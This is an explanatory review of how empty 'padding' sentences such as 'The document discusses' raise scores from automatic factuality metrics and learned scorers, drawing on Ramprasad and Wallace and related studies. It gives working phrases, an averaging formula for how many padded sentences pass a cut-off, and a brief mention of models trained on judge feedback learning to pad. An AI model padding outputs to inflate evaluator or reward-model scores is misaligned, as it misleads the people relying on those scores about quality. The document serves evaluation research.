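# Gaming automatic text-quality metrics by adding sentences that say nothing

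## What does it mean to game a text metric with empty sentences?

Automatic text metrics are programs that give a piece of writing a score meant to reflect its quality. Researchers use them to grade summaries, translations and chatbot answers when there are too many for a team of people to read. With some of these metrics, adding a sentence that tells the reader nothing, and changing nothing else, raises the score.

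*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives an example using AlignScore, a trained program that checks whether a summary agrees with the document it summarises. AlignScore gave 0.33 to the one-sentence summary "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013". When Ramprasad and Wallace added the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses", the score rose to 0.76. The added sentence contains no evidence about the console or the date. The first score was too low if the document supports the date, and the second is far too high if it doesn't. Ramprasad and Wallace label the example as cherry-picked, and the average effect in their experiment was smaller.

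### What the metrics are for, and how they work

Human judgements remain the standard for evaluating generated text, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) explains that researchers therefore often use automatic metrics instead to measure day-to-day progress and tune their systems. People now also use the scores to rank systems on leaderboards, choose texts for datasets and train new models. A filter that kept every summary scoring above 0.5 would have rejected the PlayStation sentence on its own but kept it with the extra sentence attached.

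The oldest metrics still in use, such as BLEU (designed for translation) and ROUGE (designed for summaries), measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference that a person wrote. They need no training, but Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that these metrics correlate poorly with human judgements of truthfulness. A summary with one wrong date, for example, still shares nearly all its words with the correct version. BERTScore and similar metrics use a neural network to compare meanings instead of matching words, but they also often fail to distinguish a fluent falsehood from a true statement.

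Metrics for factual errors mostly compare the text with its source. Some use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another (a task also called natural language inference, or NLI). SummaC, for example, scores every summary sentence against every document sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. The rule for combining scores into one is called aggregation, and a version of SummaC replaces part of that rule with a trained component. In question-answering metrics, one model writes questions from the summary, another looks for the answers in the document, and the metric checks whether the answers match.

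Developers also train specialised scorers for the checking task itself. Examples include AlignScore; UniEval, which turns evaluation into a yes-or-no question for a language model; and MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model trained on artificially created factual errors. Low cost is a large part of their appeal. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, MiniCheck matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

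An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. It needs no special training and can grade almost anything a prompt can describe. Some pipelines use the language model more narrowly, to split an answer into single claims, which a model then checks one at a time.

Reward models do much the same thing as metrics but come from a different research community. A reward model scores another model's output during training, which pushes that model towards higher scores. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two fields are solving the same problem under different names, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing between them. According to the paper, the main difference between the scorers themselves is that metrics tend to specialise, while reward models have to cover many tasks. It also notes that developers commonly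 use metrics to generate training data for reward models, so a flaw in a metric can end up in a reward model. Here, "learned scorer" means any trained model that takes a text, often with a source or question, and returns a number or a preference.

"Factuality" can refer to two different properties. A summary is factually consistent if the source document supports what it says. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that someone can verify as true, regardless of which document the writer used. If a newspaper article gets a launch date wrong, a summary that repeats the date is consistent with the article, but the date is still false. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on copyright risk, scores generated biographies by factual precision, which it defines as the fraction of claims that the evidence supports. Precision also doesn't measure how much a text tells the reader, so *Factuality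 on Demand* (2026) reports both the proportion of each answer's facts that Wikipedia confirms and the total number of facts, right or wrong.

### A definition

Let x be the source or question, y the text under evaluation, and p some words added to the end of it. Write s for the score and q for the true quality, the thing that s is supposed to track. Padding is added text that gives the reader no new relevant information, and a padding exploit is a case where

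s(x, y + p) > s(x, y) while q(x, y + p) ≤ q(x, y).

Anyone can check the first half by running the scorer with and without the added sentences, but the second half needs an argument because nobody can measure q directly.

Part of that argument comes from information theory. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Suppose a good text is one that reveals a lot about an independent reference answer to the same task. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no transformation of the text can increase this amount without further access to the reference or the task. Adding the same sentence to every text is such a transformation, and a reader can reverse it by deleting the sentence. The padded text therefore carries exactly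 as much information about the reference as the original, but takes longer to read.

The theorem applies only when the added words do not depend on the source document. A sentence copied from that document can carry information about what a good answer contains.

Single examples such as the PlayStation summary show that an exploit exists. To find out whether a scorer has a general weakness, Xu and colleagues apply the same change to a whole set of texts and average the differences:

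mean change = (1/n) × Σ [s(xᵢ, yᵢ + p) − s(xᵢ, yᵢ)].

In their setting, the scorer compares the text with a reference answer, which takes the place of x. The scorer fails if the mean change in score is significantly above zero on a paired t-test. One of their tests, "meaningless elongation", adds the same empty filler sentences to every text. Passing means only that the average score did not detectably rise, so individual texts may still gain a good deal.

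*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard. It damages good texts on purpose and requires the score to fall, so a score that stays level counts as a failure. This is reasonable for damaged texts but may be too strict for one harmless extra sentence, and the definition above accepts a level score.

Appending a sentence is a cleaner test than rewriting the text, because it leaves every original word in place. Errors such as a wrong date remain, and any change in the score comes from the addition. Ramprasad and Wallace also asked GPT-4 to paraphrase and simplify summaries without changing their meaning, but they acknowledge that some of the rewrites may have introduced errors. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they used a model to reword peer reviews. The new version might be better organised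 than the original, which makes a higher score harder to fault.

The one exception is an added sentence that changes how a reader interprets the text before it. Ramprasad and Wallace tried the filler "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ", which hedges everything above it. A strict reader could argue that the summary now claims less than it did.

### Five kinds of added text

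Experiments have used quite different kinds of "empty" text. The first two examples below come from Ramprasad and Wallace, the repetition example uses He and colleagues' method, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Kind | Example | Does it claim anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free sentence | "The document discusses." | No; it is not even a complete sentence |
| Self-assertion | "The claim is consistent with the information the document discusses." | Yes, about the text itself |
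| Trivially true claim | "The PlayStation 4 is a product." | Yes, but the reader knew it already |
| Repetition | The last four words of the text, pasted in again ten times | Nothing that the text has not claimed already |
| True but irrelevant source sentence | In a summary about a console's price, a line from the same article about the weather on launch day | Yes, and the source supports it |

Content-free sentences and repetition are the clear cases of padding. Vague truisms also count as content-free. For example, Ramprasad and Wallace also tried a sentence about complex topics needing "a multifaceted approach", which makes a claim of sorts, but not about the subject of the summary.

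Strictly speaking, a self-assertion has content, because it claims that the text is right. If the text contains an error, that claim is false too, so the padded summary has two errors instead of one. The wording in the PlayStation example is even odder, because it claims that the summary *entails* the document's information. A faithful summary follows from its document, but to entail the document's information it would have to imply everything in it, which one sentence about a release date can hardly do. Adding a false self-assertion is still an exploit, since it raises the score of a summary it has made worse.

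Whether a claim is trivial depends on what the reader can take for granted. *FrankenReport* (2026), a paper on generating long reports, measures this by weighting each claim c as −log Pr(c | H), where H is a set of claims that anyone could assume from the topic. A claim that is nearly certain given H has a weight close to 0. "The PlayStation 4 is a product" would get almost no weight, though a plain measure of precision would count it as one full verified fact.

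The irrelevant source sentence is the hardest case to judge. It is true, supported by the document, and informative. A metric that reports average support across sentences arguably should go up, because a larger share of the summary is now supported. Ramprasad and Wallace grant that such a sentence is consistent, but object that it corrects none of the existing errors, so it should not raise a faulty summary's score above that of a version with the mistake fixed. That seems right for most uses, since an accurate remark about the weather doesn't help a reader who acts on a wrong date. But the objection depends on what the score is for, so evidence from this kind of padding deserves less weight than evidence from "The document discusses".

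### Length bias and hidden instructions

Length bias is a scorer's tendency to rate longer (or shorter) texts higher when quality is held equal. A padding exploit, by contrast, can depend on which words are added. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to compare additions of equal length and different content. If one three-word addition changes the score and another does not, length cannot explain the change.

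Length bias can also favour short texts. BARTScore, a metric that He and colleagues tested, rates a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. The logarithm of each word's probability is zero or negative, so a plain sum keeps falling as the text grows. BARTScore takes the average per word instead. But when He and colleagues submitted whole news articles as "summaries" of themselves, the copies averaged −0.37 on one variant, against −1.38 for the human-written summaries (higher is better). Without the per-word averaging, the human-written summaries scored higher, at −83 against −166 for the copies. He and colleagues do not recommend dropping the averaging, because that would favour summaries that are too short.

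Hidden instructions are a separate problem, in which someone tries to steer the judge's verdict by planting words addressed to it in the text. Padding such as "The summary is consistent with the document" contains no command, only a statement that any reader can see and check. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. He et al. found that worthless text written to steer UniEval could earn high marks, even though UniEval's developers had not trained it to follow instructions. A summary's claim about its own quality may work on some scorers for a similar reason, by making a favourable answer look like the natural continuation. The difference matters most for defence, because a filter that searches for commands will miss padding such as "The document discusses".

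### When a measure becomes a target

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart's law began with an observation about monetary policy: statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

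Developers normally validate a text metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings on ordinary texts. Xu and colleagues call this statistical alignment and distinguish it from strategic alignment, a metric's resistance to changes that add no relevant information. The usual validation tests only the first. Ordinary summaries rarely state that they are accurate, so testing a metric on them reveals little about how it would score a summary that does.

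A padding exploit can also be unintentional. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which applies Goodhart's law to language model evaluation, follows a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four ways for a proxy to fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A contestant who pads a leaderboard entry is the adversarial case. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a model that trains on a judge's feedback may pick up the judge's preference for wordy answers. Both cases count as padding exploits because the definition refers only to scores and quality.

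## How much do empty sentences raise factuality scores?

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six factuality metrics. On four of them, adding one empty sentence to the end of a summary raised the score by an average of 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real factual error did. Of the other two, scores hardly changed on one, and the other, a prompted language model, gave the padded summaries lower scores. The paper was first posted in November 2024, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

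### Earlier tests inserted errors

Researchers had tested factuality metrics on altered summaries before, but mostly to see whether the score falls when a summary gets worse. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three factual errors into human-written summaries and checked whether the average score fell as the errors added up. They tried ten metrics on 500 summaries from each of three datasets. On short BBC news summaries, ROUGE-1, which here counts the single words a summary shares with its source, rose from an average of 10.61 for correct summaries to 10.92 for summaries with three errors that didn't involve names or other entities.

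Gabriel and colleagues also listed five conditions for a factuality metric. Its scores should have meaningful upper and lower bounds, fall as errors increase, respond to every type of error, work across subject areas, and correlate with human judgement. In discussing the bounds, they noted that a metric running from 0 to 1 should give an empty summary a score near 0. They treated the empty summary as hypothetical and did not test it, but a summary that consists only of "The document discusses" comes very close to one.

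In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) sorted 140 wrong verdicts from FactCC, an entailment-based checker, by cause. The most common cause, at 31.4%, was that an accurate claim left out some detail from the source. They then wrote four rules that swap a word for its opposite, edit a number, replace a name, or delete a clause. Applying these rules to six sets of claims gave them 24 test sets for six checkers. FactCC judged 86% of the claims in its own test set correctly, but only 13% after swapping words for their opposites had made the claims false.

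When Chen and colleagues added 34,912 altered examples to a training set of 50 million, accuracy on those false claims rose from 9% to 80%, and accuracy on the original test set barely changed. The same rules produced the test examples and the new training examples, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of change. None of the four rules adds empty text. Deleting a clause is close to the reverse of padding, and it normally leaves a claim true, but FactCC rejected a quarter of the claims shortened this way in its own test set.

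### How Ramprasad and Wallace found their phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether a score rises when nothing has improved. They chose six metrics to cover the main methods. QuestEval is a question-answering metric, and SummaC-Conv is the version of SummaC whose aggregation step includes a trained component. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialised scorers. ChatGPT-DA, short for "direct assessment", prompts GPT-4 to rate a summary's consistency.

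The summaries came from five collections that include human judgements of consistency. AggreFact (news) and FacEval (dialogues) contain summaries by older models trained specifically to summarise. LLM-AggreFact, GenAudit and LLM-dialogue contain summaries by large language models, on material ranging from news and Reddit posts to clinical records. Including both kinds matters because the newer models make different errors from the older ones. All the text is in English, so the results provide little evidence about metrics for other languages.

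To find phrases that might raise scores, they took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for pairs of adjacent words that were unusually common there. They ranked the pairs by TF-IDF, which favours terms frequent in some texts and rare in others, and kept the top 100 across all the metrics. The list included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "The document discusses". They added a second phrase stating that the summary is consistent with its source, and adapted its wording to what each metric checks. For example, the MiniCheck version uses "the claim" and the SummaC-Conv version uses "the summary".

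The search could only suggest candidates, since a pair of words may be common in high-scoring summaries simply because accurate summarisers tend to use it. Ramprasad and Wallace then tested the phrases by inserting them and measuring the change in score. The process was partly manual, as they acknowledge, so a more systematic search might find phrases with a larger effect.

### The size of the effect

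Each phrase was tested first in place of the summary and then added to the end of it. On their own, the phrases scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. If a leaderboard used only one of these scores, a program that printed "The document discusses" for every document could beat systems that actually summarise. One could still defend the metrics, since that phrase contains no false claim for them to detect.

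The average gain of 0.1 to 0.15 is for phrases added as suffixes, and is much smaller than the 0.43 gain in the PlayStation example. Leaderboards usually rank systems by average score, so the average gain is the right figure for judging how far padding could move a system up. It is less useful for a filter that keeps summaries above a cut-off, because the damage depends on how many faulty summaries padding lifts above that cut-off.

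To judge whether a gain of 0.1 is large, Ramprasad and Wallace compared it with the gain from using a better summariser. They took 115 pairs of documents and summaries for which they knew which model wrote the summary, and compared the scores of large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini with those of smaller ones such as Llama-7B and BART. Replacing a summary with a fixed phrase raised scores three to eight times as much as moving from a smaller model to a larger one. Adding the phrase to the end of a summary raised scores about as much as moving to a larger model.

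The "three to eight times" figure needs careful interpretation. On SummaC-Conv, adding the fixed phrase raised the score by nearly 0.2, while using the better model raised it by almost nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero makes any gain look huge. The ratio may reflect the metric's insensitivity to better summaries as much as the phrase's effect. The estimate of the real improvement is also rough because it uses only 115 pairs spread over at least six models.

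Another objection is that real summaries don't end with the fragment "The document discusses", so the test uses input that the metrics' developers never planned for. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers offer these metrics for scoring any summary against any document, so it isn't clear what normal input would be. This reply is convincing for leaderboards and training, where higher scores are rewarded and unusual text is therefore likely to appear. It is less convincing for researchers scoring ordinary summaries that nobody has altered to raise their scores, for whom the metrics' everyday mistakes are a bigger concern.

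### A platitude and a hedge

An appendix reports the same test with two other fillers, the platitude "In any case, understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach" and the hedge about "one possible understanding". The platitude lowered scores on all six metrics. The hedge raised scores on MiniCheck and UniEval by about as much as the original phrases had, but lowered them on SummaC-Conv and AlignScore.

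Both fillers are ten words long, but MiniCheck and UniEval gave higher scores after one and lower scores after the other, so length can't explain the gains. The wording matters, and its effect depends on the metric. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore responded only to the phrases from the main experiment, while MiniCheck and UniEval also responded to a neutral sentence that refers to the summary.

The platitude result also limits the claim that these metrics reward empty text in general. A strict checker could reasonably penalize the platitude, because a document about a games console doesn't support a general remark about complex topics. But by that standard it should also penalize the hedge, because a news article doesn't support a statement about how people might interpret its summary.

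### Corrections and harmless edits

To see how real improvements change the metrics' scores, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries from GenAudit that people had marked as inconsistent with their source. Each comes with a minimally corrected version, which a good metric should score clearly higher. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that should not affect factual consistency, such as paraphrasing, reordering the sentences, swapping in synonyms, or adding the least relevant sentence from the source. These edits should hardly change the score.

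The table sets these results beside those for the empty suffixes.

| Metric | After a factual correction | After an irrelevant source sentence | After an empty suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | One of the two largest rises | Little change |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | One of the two largest rises | Rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | Rise similar to a correction | Rise |
| AlignScore | Large rise | Rise similar to a correction | Rise |
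| MiniCheck | Large rise | Rise, but smaller than for a correction | Rise |
| ChatGPT-DA | Large rise | Rise, but smaller than for a correction | Fall |

In the first version of the paper, one passage reports that correcting errors raises SummaC-Conv scores slightly, while another reports no increase. Either way, adding empty sentences to a faulty summary would raise its SummaC-Conv score more than fixing the mistake.

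Adding an irrelevant source sentence raised the score on every metric, and on four of them it raised the score at least as much as correcting an error did. A user who compares two versions of a summary by score could therefore choose the one that keeps the error and adds a sentence over the one that corrects the error.

Ramprasad and Wallace found that empty suffixes left QuestEval's score unchanged or lower, because the metric generated questions from the empty phrases and these added noise. But the score also failed to respond to corrections, and it changed sharply in response to irrelevant source sentences. A metric can resist padding because it is insensitive to factual accuracy, so resistance alone is a poor reason to choose one.

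The metrics also had trouble with negation. In one example, GPT-4 reworded a sentence saying that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author "did not realize" it wasn't on that day. The meaning is the same, but such edits lowered scores on every metric, especially MiniCheck, UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. Real errors in the rewrites could justify some of the drop, but Ramprasad and Wallace checked a sample and believe such errors are rare.

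### Why the prompted model resisted

ChatGPT-DA was the only metric that both responded well to corrections and gave lower scores after the empty suffixes were added. Ramprasad and Wallace attribute this to how strictly it follows its instructions. When they asked the model to explain its scores, it identified the added phrase as misleading in several cases. This is suggestive, but a language model's explanation of its score isn't always reliable. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt puts the question about consistency in words, and the model can work out that an added sentence is irrelevant to it.

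ChatGPT-DA's resistance is incomplete, since its score went up when the hedge about differing interpretations replaced the whole summary. It is also only one model with one prompt, so its results don't show that prompted judges resist padding in general.

ChatGPT-DA may also score a summary against what the model learned in training, instead of against the source document, when the two conflict. The specialised metrics may not share this weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace warn that it matters most for specialised subjects and information that changes over time, where the source may contain facts the model hasn't learned.

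Ramprasad and Wallace conclude in the abstract of their revised paper that ChatGPT-DA probably relies more on its own knowledge than on the source document. If they are right, a high score from ChatGPT-DA is weak evidence that the document supports the summary, even if padding has little effect on the score.

The revised paper ends with recommendations for better benchmarks and more robust metrics. It doesn't test whether any of them would stop the empty phrases from raising scores.

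### How much do the metrics depend on surface features?

If a metric responds to superficial properties of a text, adding one of them should raise the text's score. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore tested how well six simple features could predict "factuality". The features were the overlap in word pairs and the similarity in meaning between summary and source, the share of the summary's names that also occur in the source, the shares of new words and new sentences in the summary, and the ratio of the source's length to the summary's.

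Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from these six numbers alone, then tested it on separate datasets. It did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on document summaries, and better than all three on dialogue summaries. AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA beat it. A metric could therefore get a respectable result on these benchmarks without checking any facts, though Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that this doesn't prove any metric uses these simple features.

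They also trained a network to predict each metric's scores from the same six features. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were moderate to strong, and weakest for UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. UniEval fits the theory poorly, because the empty phrases raised its scores even though those scores depended relatively little on these features. The features therefore explain only part of why padding raises UniEval's scores.

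The revised version uses the shallow classifier to divide the summaries into easy cases, where surface features are enough to judge the summary, and hard cases, where they are not. Ramprasad and Wallace found that all the metrics did substantially worse on the hard cases. This would happen if the metrics relied on surface features, but there are other explanations. Hard cases probably contain subtler errors, which even a sound metric would be more likely to miss. They may also contain more summaries that people labelled wrongly, since a wrong label would often conflict with the surface features. A metric that judged such a summary correctly would be scored as wrong.

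*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) provides independent evidence from tests of five checkers: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. It grouped claims by the fraction of their word pairs that also appear in the source. The checkers often accepted unsupported claims that copied much of the source's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words.

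This bias towards overlap could explain why adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source raises scores, since the copy overlaps with the source completely. It can't be the main reason that adding "The document discusses" raises them, because few news articles or dialogues contain those words.

### Metrics with the same accuracy disagree about individual claims

Padding is one problem among several for anyone who relies on these scores. Godbole and Jia used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets that they split into 14, and compared checkers that look equally good on its leaderboard. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy:

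balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected).

The two best checkers were the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which scored 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76.2%. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged as unsupported. Checkers can also have the same average score while making different kinds of errors. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's two rates were nearly the reverse.

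The choice of checker affects how good a summarising system appears. On the TofuEval-MediaSum dataset, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room left for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a smaller version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2, even though the two had the same balanced accuracy. The errors grew when Godbole and Jia scored whole responses, counting a response as unsupported if any claim in it was. GPT-4 Turbo then underestimated the room for improvement by 18.3 points, and the small MiniCheck overestimated it by 21.2.

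Rankings were somewhat more reliable. On the eight datasets with output from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and the larger MiniCheck 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels show none or by missing one that exists. No checker ranked a system significantly higher when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. But most of the systems were too close for the human labels to separate, so a small gain from padding could decide their order.

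Godbole and Jia reduced the errors in the estimated rates by adjusting the cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". They set the cut-off using human labels for one system's output, then applied it to the other systems. On one of four datasets, the average error fell from 15.4 to 6.0 percentage points. This works if the checker errs in a similar way for every system, so it would not correct for padding if only some systems padded their output.

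Comparing several metrics isn't a reliable way to detect padding either, because metrics that score ordinary errors differently can still share a weakness. SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are all vulnerable to the empty suffixes.

### Long documents and newer scorers

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated part of Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment on science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. The average source length ranged from about 5,200 to 16,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many metrics can't take in that much text, so the researchers compared each summary sentence with the most similar passages in the source, kept its best score, and averaged over the sentences. They applied seven harmless edits and scored the results with six metrics, four of which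 Ramprasad and Wallace had also used.

Negation caused problems again. UniEval's scores fell for negated summaries in all three subject areas. MiniCheck, here in its 7-billion-parameter version, was otherwise the steadiest of the six metrics, but it also handled negation poorly, most of all in the legal texts. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation or compression. Mujahid and colleagues inserted an irrelevant source sentence in one of their edits but did not test content-free phrases, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about padding.

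All six metrics in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment date from 2021 to 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The gain of 0.1 to 0.15 was measured on those older metrics, so the same phrases could raise the scores of a metric released in 2025 or 2026 by a different amount.

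## Why does adding empty text raise the score?

Padding raises a score when the added sentence scores well by itself and the rule for combining sentence scores lets it make up for a worse sentence elsewhere in the text. Both conditions are necessary. A faulty summary would gain nothing from adding "The document discusses" if the metric gave that phrase 0.98 but used the lowest sentence score as the score for the whole summary. It would also gain nothing if the metric averaged its sentence scores but gave empty sentences 0.

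### What averaging does

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs an entailment model on every pair. This produces a table of probabilities, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest probability in each column and averages them.

In the paper's worked example, the three sentences of a summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, the last because nothing in the source document supports it. The average is 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the average to 0.985, as it should, but adding another high-scoring sentence also raises it, even though the unsupported sentence is still in the summary.

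Suppose a summary has n sentences with a mean score of m, and someone adds k sentences that each score a. If the metric scores each sentence separately, the original scores don't change, and

new mean = (nm + ka) / (n + k)

change = k(a − m) / (n + k).

Adding a sentence raises a summary's mean score m whenever the sentence's own score a is greater than m, even if both scores are low. As the number of added sentences k grows, the new mean approaches a, so padding can never lift a summary's score above a. If the summary already scores more than a, padding lowers its score.

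Short, low-scoring summaries gain the most. Adding one sentence that scores a = 0.99 raises a one-sentence summary from 0.2 to about 0.6, but raises a ten-sentence summary with a mean of 0.8 by less than 0.02. The average also gives every sentence the same weight, so a three-word fragment counts as much as a long sentence full of facts.

If every system pads equally, the ranking may not change at all. For two summaries of the same length with the same padding, the gap between their scores shrinks to n/(n + k) of its original size, but the better one stays ahead. Padding helps a contestant on a leaderboard only when the others pad less. It can still do damage where there is a fixed cut-off. To lift a mean of m above a cut-off t that lies between m and a, the number of added sentences has to satisfy

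k > n(t − m) / (a − t).

### Other ways to combine the scores

The table applies three aggregation rules to Laban and colleagues' example, supposing that someone adds a sentence that scores 0.99.

| Rule | Before | After | Effect of padding in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.75 | Rises if the padding scores above the mean |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.04 | Can never rise |
| Sum | 2.01 | 3.00 | Can never fall, if no sentence score is negative |

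Using the minimum sentence score blocks this kind of padding because adding a number to a list can't raise the smallest number in it. It doesn't help when the phrase replaces the summary, because the phrase is then the only sentence and its score is the minimum. Laban and colleagues tried the minimum but chose the mean because it was more accurate on their benchmark.

A sum makes sense when the score is meant to measure an amount. UniEval uses one to score the "engagingness" of chatbot replies. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats engagingness as the total volume of interesting facts in a reply. Recall, the share of the important points that a text covers, behaves similarly. An empty sentence covers no new point, but the text still covers all the points it did before, so adding the sentence doesn't lower recall.

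Some scorers process the whole text at once and return one number. No formula gives the effect of padding on that number, because the added words can change how the model processes everything else. When Laban and colleagues gave an entailment model their example three-sentence summary as a whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, despite the unsupported sentence. So a whole-text scorer can miss a bad sentence even though it doesn't average sentence scores. But padding mostly failed to raise scores from ChatGPT-DA, which also rates the whole summary.

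Splitting the text into sentences was meant to fix errors like the 0.91. With an entailment model trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 56.4% on whole texts, where guessing would give 50%, and 70.3% on sentence pairs. After training on a further dataset, VitaminC, the model reached 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs. Scoring sentence by sentence was therefore partly a way around the weaknesses of a particular model, and it introduced the average that padding raises.

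### Four examples against the formula

Ramprasad and Wallace print one example for each of the four metrics that padding affected, giving the scores of a one-sentence summary, the padding phrase alone, and the two together. With one sentence of each kind, the formula predicts a combined score halfway between the other two. The last column below is calculated from their printed figures and does not appear in their paper.

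| Metric | Original | Phrase alone | Both together | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.735 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.4925 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.625 |

UniEval and MiniCheck match the plain average, apart from rounding, while the other two far exceed it. These examples show little about typical scores because Ramprasad and Wallace selected them.

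UniEval's match is what its design predicts. For consistency, it puts a question to a language model, "Is this claim consistent with the document?", and computes

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability that the model produces that word as its answer. Zhong and colleagues calculate this separately for each sentence and take the mean.

MiniCheck's match is harder to explain. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a metric that checks one sentence at a time, comparing it with each available document and keeping the best result. That rule doesn't determine how to combine the scores of several sentences. The 0.49 may come from code that scored the two sentences separately and averaged them, or from a single pass over both that happened to give the midpoint. An average seems more likely, because *MiniCheck* reports that most fact-checkers return scores close to one end of the range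 or the other, so a single pass would be less likely to produce a middling score.

The padded text in this example, a false-sounding claim that water has "structural memory", would still fail at MiniCheck's default cut-off of 0.5. If the metric does average, the formula above gives k > 1.03, so a second copy of "The document discusses" would raise the score to about 0.66, enough to pass.

### Two scores that are too high for an average

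If the original sentence kept its score, a plain average cannot explain the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv results. Even if the added phrase had scored a perfect 1, the averages would have been only 0.665 and 0.63, below the actual scores. Either the original sentence scored higher once the phrase followed it, or the metric combined the scores in some other way.

SummaC-Conv scores each summary sentence from its whole column of probabilities, whereas the simpler version keeps only the highest one. SummaC-Conv sorts the column into 50 bins and counts how many document sentences fall in each. A small trained layer turns the 50 counts into one number, and the metric averages these numbers over the summary. Laban and colleagues trained that layer with a loss function that requires probabilities, so the numbers have to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 at some point.

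If that conversion comes after the averaging, the average is not a plain average of probabilities. A common conversion works on log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds of 0.26 and 0.99 are about −1.05 and 4.60, and their mean, 1.77, converts back to a probability of 0.855, close to the reported 0.85. This is only a conjecture from one example, and because the published scores are rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.89. If the conjecture is right, padding raises a SummaC-Conv score more easily than it would raise a plain average, because a score very close to 1 outweighs a moderately low one.

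The same calculation gives 0.72 for AlignScore, which is still too low. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and splits the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. By that method, the padded PlayStation summary should have scored 0.63. For the summary to reach 0.76, the sentence about the release date would have had to score 0.59 instead of 0.33.

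One possible explanation is a small difference in punctuation: the padded version ends with a full stop, and the original sentence, as printed, doesn't. Punctuation can affect a neural network's output, but the UniEval example has the same difference and still matches the average. Alternatively, the software may have scored the padded text in one piece, so that the added phrase changed how the model processed the sentence before it. The printed scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

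The formula loosely fits the averages over the full experiment. Appending a phrase raised scores about half as much as replacing the summary with it. The formula predicts this ratio for one-sentence texts, and many of the texts in the experiment were single-sentence claims. For three-sentence summaries, it predicts that appending raises scores only a quarter as much as replacing.

### Why an empty phrase can score above 0.9

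Averaging explains how a high-scoring phrase raises a summary's score, but not why the phrase itself scores so high. Ramprasad and Wallace measured the high scores but did not test what causes them, so the explanations below are conjectures, some better supported than others.

The simplest explanation is that the source does support the phrase "The document discusses". Every document discusses something, so no source could contradict it. A strict definition of support would also accept empty text. In one experiment, *MiniCheck* splits each claim into single facts and accepts the claim only if the document supports all of them. A claim that contains no facts would pass because there would be nothing to check.

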